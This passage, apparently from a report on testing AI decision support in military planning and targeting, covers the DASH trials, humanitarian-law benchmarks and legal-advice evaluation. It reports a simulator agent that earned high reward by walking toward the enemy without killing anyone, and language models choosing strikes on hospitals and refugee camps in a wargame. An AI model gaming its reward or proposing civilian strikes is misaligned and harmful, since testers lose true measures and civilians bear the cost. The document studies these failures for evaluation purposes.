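A system can also learn to earn points without doing what its designer wanted. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype planning tool for small units, developed at the US Army Cyber Institute. The tool connects a map application that troops already use to a combat simulator, where software learns by trial and error which actions earn points. In the main test, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy a similar enemy squad in a digital copy of a mock village at the Army's training centre in California. Corbett allowed six hours, because squad and platoon leaders often have only hours to plan, and used a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000.

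He trained five versions of the system. All finished training in under four hours, and their rewards levelled off, which usually means that a system has stopped learning. But none achieved the ratio of enemy killed to friendly survivors that would count as success, and four killed nobody, including the version with the highest average reward (8.66).

The values in the reward table may explain this. The squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed and 0.002 for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy. An attempt could last 5,000 steps. If the squad made a decision at every step, it could earn up to 10 points by walking towards the enemy, compared with 9.5 for killing ten soldiers and destroying their squad. Corbett's own explanation is that training settled too early on routes that were better than similar ones but not the best available.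 Both may be right, and in either case a tester who looked only at the rewards would have thought the system was working.

Corbett concludes that this kind of learning alone is unlikely to be enough. He proposes having the software improve the squad leader's own plan, but he has not yet tested that. The simulator leaves out much of what would matter in a village fight, since soldiers cannot enter buildings or take cover in them. A study with human users is still to come.

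### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has gone further in comparing machines with people. In 2025 it held three trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and an in-house team worked with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The teams built software for one part of battle management at a time.

In DASH-1, held in April, the task was to decide which actions, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying something on the map, were possible, permitted and desirable. Four companies and the in-house team took part, with American and Canadian battle managers. Participants first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then tackled similar scenarios with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that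 average decision time fell to a seventh. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone, with a similar error rate.

This trial tested people working with the system, but they all did the unaided run first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Some had also spent days helping the developers improve the tools. The published error comparison is between the software and people, so it doesn't show whether people made fewer mistakes with the software's help.

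DASH-2, in July, focused on choosing the best available weapon or other asset against a target. Six companies and one military team took part. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the software. The software responded in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people alone and was about as accurate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. That is far more than anyone could read, so most were of no use to the person choosing.

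The reported speed gains for DASH-2 vary with the source and with what was measured. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, says in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that recommendations came 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same programme, said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. The software was therefore 120 times faster at producing its full set of plans, or 400 times faster per plan, which is the figure in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). None of these figures comes with a separate time for a person to read the options and pick one, so they don't show how much sooner a commander would have a decision.

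Claude also said that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that relies on an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. A tired officer could easily miss such a mistake. Claude blamed the two-week development time, which left little room for checks. According to the Department of War, one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of one company's recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, but a new test would have to confirm that prediction.

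Officials can truthfully say the software matched human accuracy even though it produced plans that would not work, because people made mistakes too. In DASH-2, Air Force personnel had to use ships, missile-defence batteries and space systems, and one of them told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' equipment. Human accuracy is a fairly low standard for the software to match when the people have not trained for the task.

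### Settling the DASH-3 figures

DASH-3, held in September, required complete courses of action for problems including planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British personnel.

Press accounts agree that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were valid, but they differ on the machines' results. The Air Force's release, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Ohlund as saying that machines were "up to 90% faster" and that the best of them achieved 97% validity. The Lithuanian news site Diena.lt, drawing on another outlet, reverses the two figures, reporting that the machines were 97% faster and that 90% of their plans were acceptable.

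*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) leaves out the qualifiers "up to" and "best", which gives the impression that AI systems in general reached 97%. The official figures are also slightly inconsistent. A 90% cut from 19 minutes leaves 1.9 minutes, but Ohlund also says that the machines needed less than one minute. He may have been using different baselines.

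### What follows from DASH-3

More than half of the professionals' plans failed. Ohlund gave some of the reasons in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training, given them about 20 pages to read beforehand and allowed an hour for the problems. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Trained joint planners might have done much better than 48%.

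The software received the same briefing as the people, but the company with the best tool had first reorganised the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The people had to remember what they had read. Some of the gap may therefore come from tidier data. Giving another group of people the same cleaned-up data in an ordinary search tool would have shown how much.

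The comparison is also between the best machine and people in general. If seven tools each produced valid plans 85% of the time and judges marked 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93%, with the excess over 85% due to luck. The Air Force could have removed this effect by choosing the winner on one set of problems and reporting its score on another. DASH-3's gap is too large for luck to explain all of it, but 97% probably overestimates how well the winning tool would do next time.

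Participants did work with the tools. One of them, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the results as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. But the published scores cover people and the best machine, not the plans that people finished with a machine's help. A commander needs a score for those plans, since Ohlund says the tools should not replace human planners.

Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense identifies who judged the plans or says whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. Neither reports how the plans fared against an opponent who could respond. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays themselves. DASH-3 was therefore a weak test of whether the developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH-2.

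Writing a course of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. If software did every step and got each right 97% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 13 right in 67% of cases (0.97¹³). People would catch some of the mistakes, but a good score on one step doesn't show that the whole process would be as reliable.

Still, military staffs in wartime do face unfamiliar problems with too little time to read about them. DASH-3 is decent evidence that well-prepared software can quickly draft plausible plans in those circumstances, but it does not show that the software improves the plans of a staff that knows the problem well.

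### Experiment 3 and the 2026 trials

A separate Air Force trial resembled the truck case more closely. According to Fletcher in *Military Times*, software developed under Maven gave recommendations to dynamic targeting teams during Experiment 3, a four-day simulated battle in June 2025. Observers compared the recommendations with the assessments of experienced personnel and called human judgment "complementary". The organisers used the more accurate human information to refine the algorithms. This is a sensible way to develop software, but it means the trial did not test one fixed version. Fletcher's account gives no accuracy or timing figures, so it provides no measure of tactical advantage.

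In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three DASH functions in a trial called MASH, so that one company's output became another's input. A captain who took part said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could now complete five or six in that time. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) also describes how participants criticised the tools while the developers sat behind them and made changes. The team's week of practice and the developers' changes could both have contributed to the gain, so new users with new problems might see a smaller one.

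In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund says analysis of the MASH data is continuing and early trends show faster decisions. Another DASH followed in July, with a Space Force member leading a mixed crew. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected workload data. If the tools reduce workload, testers will still need to find out what people do with the attention this frees.

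### Twenty people and two thousand

In the best-known claim for Maven, Probasco says that about 20 people using it matched the 2003 cell of more than 2,000. "Matched" could refer to the number of targets handled, the time taken or the quality of the decisions, and a cell that matches another on one of these may do worse on the others. The two cells also worked through different targets, and only the 2003 cell was at war.

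The two headcounts should also cover the same kinds of staff. If the 2,000 includes people who supported the cell from elsewhere, the modern figure should include the analysts who supply Maven's inputs and the engineers who maintain it. Everyone needed for round-the-clock shifts should count too.

Even if the headcounts were exact, the difference between them would include the effect of two decades of other improvements. Suppose that a cell with today's sensors, networks and procedures, but no Maven, would need 200 people (an invented figure). Maven would then account for a tenfold saving, which would still be impressive, and the other improvements for another tenfold. To measure Maven's share, evaluators could give two cells the same modern equipment and targets, let only one use Maven, and vary the size of both.

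A smaller staff makes a headquarters easier to move and hide, and frees people for other work. These benefits can indirectly give the force a tactical advantage if it makes use of them.

### When a check is worth the time

If machine plans sometimes fail, somebody has to check them, and checking uses up some of the time saved. Suppose the software writes a plan in one minute and 90% of its plans are valid. An officer spends six minutes checking each one, catches 80% of the bad plans and rejects no good ones. All these figures are invented. Out of 100 plans, 90 are good and 10 are bad. The officer catches eight of the bad ones, so the cell accepts 92:

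90 / 92 = 97.8% valid, after seven minutes

In the other eight cases the cell has no plan and must ask for another. If each new plan takes the same time and has the same chance of success, the average wait for an accepted plan is 7 / 0.92, or about 7.6 minutes. People took 19 minutes in DASH-3, so the time saved is about 60% rather than 95%.

Whether to do the six-minute check depends on how much harm a bad plan would do and how likely the target is to leave in the meantime. Carrying out a good plan has a value of 1, carrying out a bad one has a value of −L, and s is the probability that the target is still there after the check. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1L. Checking first has an expected value of s × (0.9 − 0.02L), assuming that the cell does nothing if it rejects the plan or the target leaves.

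| Cost of a bad plan (L) | Value of acting at once | Value of checking, if the target stays | Checking is better when the chance of the target staying is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0% |

If the worst outcome is a wasted missile, even a 10% risk of losing the truck means the check isn't worth making. If a bad plan would do nine times as much harm as a good one would do good, the check is worth making even when the truck will probably leave. The legal duty to take precautions still applies, however attractive an immediate strike looks.

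Sometimes the check causes no delay. If the drone with the smaller missile needs eight minutes to arrive, the officer can check the plan while the drone flies, and the commander can still cancel. But checking all ten plans that the DASH-2 software produced in eight seconds would take an hour at this rate, so a staff would have to check only the top one or two and rely on the software's ranking for the rest.

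The 80% catch rate is the least certain figure in the example. An officer who spends the same six minutes but catches only 40% of bad plans raises validity to just 93.8%, and careful checking is harder to sustain when there are many plans. Testers can measure the catch rate by slipping plans with known faults into an exercise. Some of the faults should be subtle, such as relying on a sensor that cannot see through that day's cloud.

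### From speed to advantage

AI advice can speed up planning without bringing a tactical advantage, for example if no aircraft is free for the next half hour. It can also produce a better plan that arrives after the enemy has moved. The table orders the evidence by how close it comes to showing a better result in battle.

| Level of evidence | What a trial has to show | Where the studies stand |
|---|---|---|
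| Speed | People reach a decision sooner, including the time they spend reading and checking | DASH-1 reports faster decisions with the software. DASH-2 mainly reports faster recommendations. MASH has only early trends and one team's account |
| Plan quality | Judges who do not know where the plans came from accept more of them | DASH-1 and DASH-2 report errors similar to people's. DASH-3 reports a large gain for the best tool over people on unfamiliar work, without saying whether the judging was blind |
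| Results against an opponent that does not adapt | The plan succeeds when someone plays it out | Schubert and colleagues find winning plans in simulation but do not compare them with human plans. Corbett's squad fails to win |
| Results against an adapting opponent | The same force does better with the system than without it | None of these studies |

Experiment 3 belongs below the first level until the Air Force releases measurements. The Maven staffing comparison belongs beside speed, because it concerns how much work a cell can do with fewer people. A study at a higher level isn't better in every respect. The Swedish simulation plays out its battles, unlike the published DASH results, but DASH involved real battle managers.

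Reaching the top level requires a two-sided exercise in which a human team plays the enemy and tries to win. That team should be free to change its plan, use decoys and jam sensors, and should not know whether its opponents have the AI system. Over many games, testers would record whether each side achieved its aim, what it lost and how many civilians it harmed.

The enemy team should also play repeatedly against the same software, as a real enemy would. Suppose a force wins 22 of 40 games with the system and 20 of 40 without it (again, invented figures). If 14 of the 22 wins came in the first 20 games and only eight in the last 20, while results without the system stayed level, the enemy had probably learned to predict the software's plans, and the force would have been better off without the system by the end of the exercise.

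## Testing legal guidance

A force using the system could win more of those games and also carry out more unlawful strikes, so testers have to assess legal guidance separately. Legal guidance includes several jobs that need different tests.

### Four kinds of legal output

| Output | What the system might tell the cell about the truck | What testers can score |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rule | Attackers must do what is feasible to verify that the truck is a military objective | Whether the rule exists, binds this force and means what the system claims |
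| Checking a plan against rules of engagement | A strike this close to a home needs a general's approval | Whether the system finds every breach that testers wrote into the plan and invents none |
| Listing missing facts or precautions | Nobody has confirmed whether the farmhouse is empty | The share of essential items it lists, and how many irrelevant ones it adds |
| Giving an opinion on proportionality | The expected harm to the family would be excessive | Whether qualified lawyers could accept the conclusion, and which facts it relies on |

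Lawyers can check a rule against its source, but an accurately quoted rule may still be the wrong one for the user. The United States has signed but not ratified Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies the proportionality rule. A system would be wrong to tell an American commander that the treaty binds him, even though much of its content binds him as customary law.

Rules of engagement are written orders, so testers can write an answer key for compliance with them. Testers take a compliant plan, introduce one breach at a time and check which breaches the system finds. They should also change the rules between runs, because a force can tighten its rules overnight and the system must then apply the new ones.

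A list of missing facts is harder to score because it has no natural end. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of such software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. For the truck, the cell would need to know what makes a vehicle a lawful target, whether this one qualifies, and whether the truck beside the farmhouse is the one the drone filmed earlier. Testers can write down the essential items at each stage before they run the system. They should penalise padding, since a cell with ten minutes can't use a list of 30 precautions, and infeasible precautions, such as sending a second drone when none is in range.

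### The reasonable commander

Lawyers assess a proportionality decision by asking what a trained and competent commander would have decided in similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information available at the time. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) explains how this "reasonable military commander" standard depends on context and judgment.

Suppose a strike on a truck carrying a launcher would probably kill two people in a nearby farmhouse. Most lawyers would accept the strike if the launcher were about to fire on a crowded town, but few would if it were broken and on its way to a repair yard. Many real cases fall between these. The commander has to weigh predicted deaths against a predicted military gain, such as delaying an enemy attack by a day, and the law provides no formula for comparing them. Two competent commanders can therefore reasonably reach opposite decisions,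 and an answer key that accepts only one of them would partly measure whether the AI system shares the temperament of the person who wrote the key.

Some armed forces use a non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher level. A strike below the cutoff can still be disproportionate if the target has little military value. Dorsey worries that such numbers encourage commanders to treat a legal judgment as arithmetic. Testers would make the same mistake if they used the cutoff as their answer key because it made scoring easy.

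Evaluators can still test an opinion on proportionality. They can check whether it states the expected harm, the anticipated advantage and the facts behind both, and whether it changes when the launcher in the scenario is broken instead of loaded. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* stresses that commanders must exhaust precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. If a smaller missile would arrive in eight minutes and spare the family, an opinion that the large bomb is proportionate omits a required precaution.

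### Whether advice narrows or widens judgment

Dorsey argues that machine advice may narrow what a commander considers. In one of her examples, a system estimates casualties early in the targeting process, and the commander later adjusts from that figure even when new information points to a different conclusion, an effect psychologists call anchoring. She also expects some commanders to assume that the software has considered everything relevant, and to lose the skill of judging a case because they rarely do it without the software.

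The narrowing may start earlier, with the choice of targets. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) uses reports about Israel's operations since October 2023 to argue that such systems increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets.

By contrast, an article in the legal journal JUSTICE argues that, until data show otherwise, nobody can dismiss the possibility that AI helps commanders uphold the law by covering more sources of information in real time. Dorsey accepts that these tools can sometimes help to protect civilians. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) points out that the legal standard for judging a force's conduct can rise when technology makes additional precautions feasible. If a system can show the cell in seconds that a family lives in the farmhouse, a commander who doesn't check will find it harder to claim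 not to have known.

The Pentagon has claimed a benefit of this kind. According to Shoker and Dorsey, it reported that its civilian-protection centre had developed a layer of data about the civilian environment for Maven, as well as an AI assistant. It also reported that the time needed to validate such data fell by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified this, and faster validation doesn't show that the data were more accurate or that anyone used them to change a strike.

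Neither side has an experimental trial that settles the disagreement. Dorsey draws on general research into human bias and on reports from recent wars, while the article in JUSTICE argues for what is possible. Their arguments also apply best to different outputs. Anchoring is a serious objection when the AI outputs a casualty figure or a verdict of "proportionate", but a much weaker one when it outputs a question such as "Is anyone in the house?"

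Testers could give some cells a list of legal questions, others a verdict with a casualty estimate, and a third group no legal advice. Every case would include a relevant fact that the system doesn't mention, such as a school bus due on the road. If the cells with the list deal with everything on it but miss the bus more often than the unaided cells, the list has narrowed their attention. The test would also show whether the list helped them notice things that the unaided cells missed.

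### Building the test set

Military lawyers should write the test cases and include lawful strikes that look alarming, such as a precise attack near a hospital that is not expected to harm anyone inside. Otherwise a system could score well by objecting to every case that mentions a hospital.

Each lawyer on a separate panel then answers every case alone, before any discussion. If at least nine out of ten agree, for example, testers can treat the case as settled and mark answers right or wrong. They should keep the other cases as a contested set, and publish the split on each case along with a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Dropping the contested cases would make the system look better by removing the questions on which a commander most needs help. If six lawyers consider a strike lawful and four do not, a system that calls it "clearly lawful" has misled the commander. A good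 answer would explain the disagreement and identify the fact it depends on.

Testers also need to present the same facts in different words. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time on each of five wordings. It gets all five right in 90% of cases if it fails the same cases every time, but in only 59% (0.9⁵) if its errors are independent. With independent errors, the advice a commander receives will often depend on how the question was worded. Testers should therefore report the share of cases that the system gets right in every wording, as well as its average accuracy.

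One useful variation swaps the two sides. In an example from *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias in how language models treat international conflicts, Saudi Arabia drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to hit one suspected militant and kills 106 Yemeni civilians. The response began by calling the attack a severe violation and a likely war crime whichever country was the attacker, but when it was Yemen, the response also cast doubt on a factual premise of the scenario. A tester who scored only the verdict would have missed this difference. Real country names also bring in facts about each side's weapons and government, so invented countries make for a cleaner test.

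Next, testers withhold a fact that the legal answer depends on, such as whether anyone is in the farmhouse. The system should ask for it. If it does, the testers supply it and see whether the advice changes. In other runs they withhold something irrelevant, such as the colour of the truck, because a system that asks about everything would pass the first test without understanding the case.

Finally, a lawyer has to confirm for each citation that the source exists, the quotation is accurate, the rule currently applies to this armed force, and the rule supports the system's point. The hardest error to catch in ten minutes is a real article cited for a point it doesn't support, because a quick search will show that the article exists.

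### Benchmarks on humanitarian law

Published benchmarks fall well short of testing the legal guidance a military staff needs. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, tested whether eight language models would refuse requests that explicitly violated humanitarian law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most of the models refused more than 90% of the 322 prompts, and the best refused over 98%. These violations were easy to recognise, but a military staff is more likely to ask about an ordinary-looking plan that is unlawful because of something nobody has mentioned. A refusal gives the staff little help with such a plan.

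*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by having them write courses of action for 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Its compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's plan respected. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0%, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%, while three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31% and 39%. Compressing the small models lowered their scores further, with Llama-3.2-3B falling from 31.0% to 7.5%, so testing the uncompressed version of a model would not show how a compressed one behaves in the field.

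Models that refused more often were not more compliant. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude refused 8.1%. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region. Li and colleagues had removed the country names, so the models may have recognised the conflicts. If so, some of their other answers may also have come from memory.

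Li and colleagues also deleted sentences from the scenarios. The score for Claude's military decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.82 when 20% of the sentences were missing, and to 0.52 when 60% were missing. Models did not reliably ask for clarification, and often relied on whatever numbers remained, such as troop counts. This is worrying, but the prompt required a course of action, which left little room for questions. The deletions were also random, so the test didn't target the facts that mattered most in law.

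Three military lawyers wrote the scoring checklists, and three language models applied them. In a check on 27 scenarios, the model judges matched the human experts 88.9% of the time with the checklists and 71.1% without them. The checklists clearly helped, but the false-alarm rates imply that only 13 of the 27 decisions were lawful, so one error changes a judge's false-alarm rate by almost eight percentage points. All three judges were also among the models being tested, so they scored their own answers. The dates are also inconsistent, since Li and colleagues say they ran the tests in January and February 2026, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 Pro until March.

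In *WARBENCH*, legal compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points across five models when they reasoned explicitly before answering. Li and colleagues suggest telling a system to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. A test team could easily try this and have human lawyers judge the results.

### "Red Lines and Grey Zones"

Other researchers study how models act when given command. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, simulated an air war among six fictional nations, with one language model playing all of them. In each of 14 turns, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, with five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, split equally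 among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

Drinkall used four metrics. The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and the dual-use target rate is the same for dual-use targets. The other two metrics use an expected death toll for each kind of target, which he took from three historical attacks. These tolls range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. One metric averages the toll over all the civilian and dual-use strikes a model chose, and the other averages the toll of the worst strike in each simulation.

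| Model | Civilian target rate | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 67% | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about 33% | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 17% | 14.77 |

The average expected toll per strike was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across all three models, it rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that would not have shown up in a test with single questions. The civilian target rate differed statistically significantly only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models did not differ significantly in how often they struck dual-use targets.

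The models rarely chose civilian targets. Six nations each taking three actions per turn over 14 turns make 252 choices, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. One deliberate attack on a hospital is still too many, but Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which half the options are strikes may have encouraged aggression, and he has no human players for comparison.

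Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Drinkall's simulation with the stronger models released since, including the commercial ones that Li and colleagues tested. A rerun still wouldn't measure legal advice, because the models' task was to choose a nation's actions, not to advise anyone on whether a strike was lawful. A model might attack a refugee camp in the game yet correctly warn a commander against doing so. It might also avoid every civilian target in the game, where the labels make them obvious, yet overlook the question of who is inside the farmhouse. The simulation is better evidence of the plans a model might propose if asked for courses of action.

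### Missed violations and false alarms

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a system meant to flag unlawful strikes. In a hypothetical example, a system reviews 1,000 proposed strikes, of which 40 are unlawful. It flags 36 of the unlawful strikes and wrongly flags 48 lawful ones. Its accuracy is 94.8%, while a system that flagged nothing would score 96% and miss every unlawful strike.

| | System flags it | System does not flag it | Total |
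|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful strikes | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Lawful strikes | 48 | 912 | 960 |

Suppose an AI system is tested on 1,000 proposed strikes, 40 of them unlawful. It misses 4 of the unlawful strikes and wrongly objects to 48 of the 960 lawful ones, so it is right about 948 strikes and its accuracy is 94.8%. A system that never objects would be right about all 960 lawful strikes and score 96%, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the useless system. Testers therefore have to report both the share of unlawful strikes the system misses, which is 10% here, and the share of lawful strikes it wrongly objects to, which is 5%.

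A lawyer using the system will also want to know how often its flags are right, which here is 36 times out of 84, or 43%. If each flag takes five minutes to review, the lawyer spends seven hours on them, including four on false alarms. The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common unlawful strikes are. With the same two error rates but only four unlawful strikes in 1,000, it would be about 7%, and lawyers might start dismissing flags unread. In a test set where half the cases are unlawful, it would be about 95%. Test sets need plenty of unlawful cases to measure the miss rate, so testers should recalculate the share for the mix of strikes that a real headquarters sees.

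Catching 36 of 40 unlawful cases still leaves the true catch rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 96%. Evaluators also need to describe each of the four misses, because missing a hospital is worse than missing an unlawful strike that the force's own rules would have stopped anyway.

Testers then have to find out which violations the system catches that the force's own lawyers would miss. If the lawyers would have caught 35 of the 40 violations unaided, and the system's 36 include all of those, the system has added one. A system that catches only 20, including all five that the lawyers miss, would be more useful to them.

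### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Whether this covers software that only gives advice is debatable. A state could argue that such software isn't a weapon because it doesn't fire anything. But "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and a system that proposes targets affects how a force attacks.

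In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) argues that states should review these systems as rigorously as the weapons they support, because their output influences decisions to use force. But she doubts that a review would be enough, since Article 36 was not written with such systems in mind and some forces test them in the field. She adds that a failure rate can mislead if the system keeps learning from new data.

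The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) finds that international talks on autonomous weapons have left out or barely explored some of the issues that decision-support systems raise.

A system can also pass a review without giving good legal guidance, which is what an evaluator has to test for. Reviewers could reasonably decide that no law prohibits using a system that misses 10% of unlawful strikes, provided that lawyers still examine every strike. A vendor who cites a successful review therefore still has to produce the test results.

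### Restraint and scale

Even if a system passes every test so far and a force uses it only for lawful strikes, total harm to civilians could still rise. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, sets out an argument he developed with Yuval Shany, another legal scholar. Humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces leave many of these targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't attack them all. Shereshevsky imagines a staff that once found 100 lawful targets a year and now has software that finds 50 a day, which enables the force to carry out more of the attacks the law allows.

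The effect can be large even when each strike does less harm. In a hypothetical case, a force carries out 100 lawful strikes a year that kill an average of two civilians each. With the new system, it halves the deaths per strike but carries out 1,000 strikes a year. Civilian deaths rise from 200 to 1,000 a year, while a score based on deaths per strike shows a 50% improvement.

Shereshevsky, whose own experiment on strike approval found no automation bias, says that this argument is theoretical. He leaves open whether states fighting a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without the software. Faster targeting might also end a war sooner, which would count in its favour. Shoker and Dorsey report that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the war, and that the monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths there in the first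 40 days. These figures can't settle the question, because nobody knows what the same campaign would have done without AI.

As one remedy, Shereshevsky discusses presuming a strike unlawful if the system helped to produce it and the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He concedes that this might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. The threshold is also the kind of number that Dorsey distrusts, although it would restrict strikes, whereas a casualty cutoff can make them easier to approve.

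Testers can look for the effect by having staffs with and without the system run the same simulated campaign over several days, using the same aircraft and ammunition. They would record the number of strikes, the total expected civilian harm and whether the force achieved its aim. They should also count the lawful targets that each staff considered but chose not to strike.

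## Testing ethical guidance

Ethical guidance is advice about choices the law leaves open, such as whether to strike a lawful target. If the law would allow a strike on a truck carrying a launcher beside a family's farmhouse, the commander still has to decide whether sparing the family is worth the risk of letting the launcher escape. Before testers can grade advice on that question, they have to decide what would make it good.

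### Four standards for ethical advice

Agreement with the law is the easiest standard to apply. It identifies advice that no commander may follow, but it can't show which of two lawful options is better. If the cell could lawfully strike now or follow the truck until it is back on the open road, a system that always recommends striking now gets full marks, even when following the truck would have no disadvantage.

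Agreement with experts is a good test measure only where the experts agree with each other, as with opinions on proportionality. Where they disagree, testers can use one expert's judgments as the standard, but the result then depends on which expert they choose. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to make three leading models of the time follow one clinician's preferences between pairs of simulated patients. Success varied greatly by model and prompting method.

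A third standard is agreement with the user's own values. It reflects the user's responsibility for the decision, but it can't show that those values are good, so an adviser that follows them will also repeat the user's mistakes.

Finally, testers can judge the reasoning behind the advice by checking whether it picks out the facts that matter, weighs them and reaches a conclusion that follows. Two opposite recommendations can then both score well. But a model's stated principles may not predict what it chooses. In an experiment reported in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026), the language model Qwen ranked a hand injury above an ear complaint in its general triage order. When choosing between just those two patients, it picked the one with the ear complaint in 199 of 200 runs. There may have been a medical reason for this, since ringing in the ears can be a sign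 of neurological damage. Even so, a tester who had seen only the general ranking would have predicted the wrong choice in almost every run.

### How In the Moment measures values

The most developed military work on the third standard is In the Moment, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 2022. In its launch notice, DARPA (2022) asked for a score of how closely an algorithm matches a person, designed to predict whether users will trust the algorithm. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions. The programme therefore goes further than decision support, because a medic who delegates no longer makes the decision. But developers could use the same method to shape advice.

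The programme began with battlefield triage, where medics decide whom to treat first because they can't treat everyone at once. Participants work through written scenarios that force a trade-off, and researchers use their choices to score them on several attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report tests with four:

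- Merit focus: how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
- Affiliation focus: how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- Personal safety: how far someone puts their own safety first when there may be danger.
- Search or stay: how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating those already found.

The next step is to build a system that matches a given person. *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the software company Kitware. A language model rates each option from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expresses an attribute, and simple arithmetic, rather than the model, then selects the option nearest the target. In one example, patient A is a soldier from the medic's own unit with substantial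 internal injuries, and patient B is an enemy with a severe thigh wound. The target for ingroup bias, which resembles affiliation focus, is 90. The model rates treating A at 100 and treating B at 0, so the system selects A.

To score the system, Adams and colleagues compare the average value of its choices with the target. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, and ignoring the sign of the difference:

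alignment score = 1 − |average value of the system's choices − target|

The scenario assigns a value of 1.0 to treating A and 0.1 to treating B. Against a target of 0.9, treating A scores 0.9 and treating B scores 0.2.

Comparing averages can hide complete disagreement between a system and a person. In an invented example, a medic repeatedly has to choose between a wounded comrade and another casualty, and always treats whoever is worse hurt. Half the time this is her comrade, so her average is 0.55. A system that always chooses whoever is less badly hurt also averages 0.55, so it gets a perfect score of 1 even though it disagrees with her in every case.

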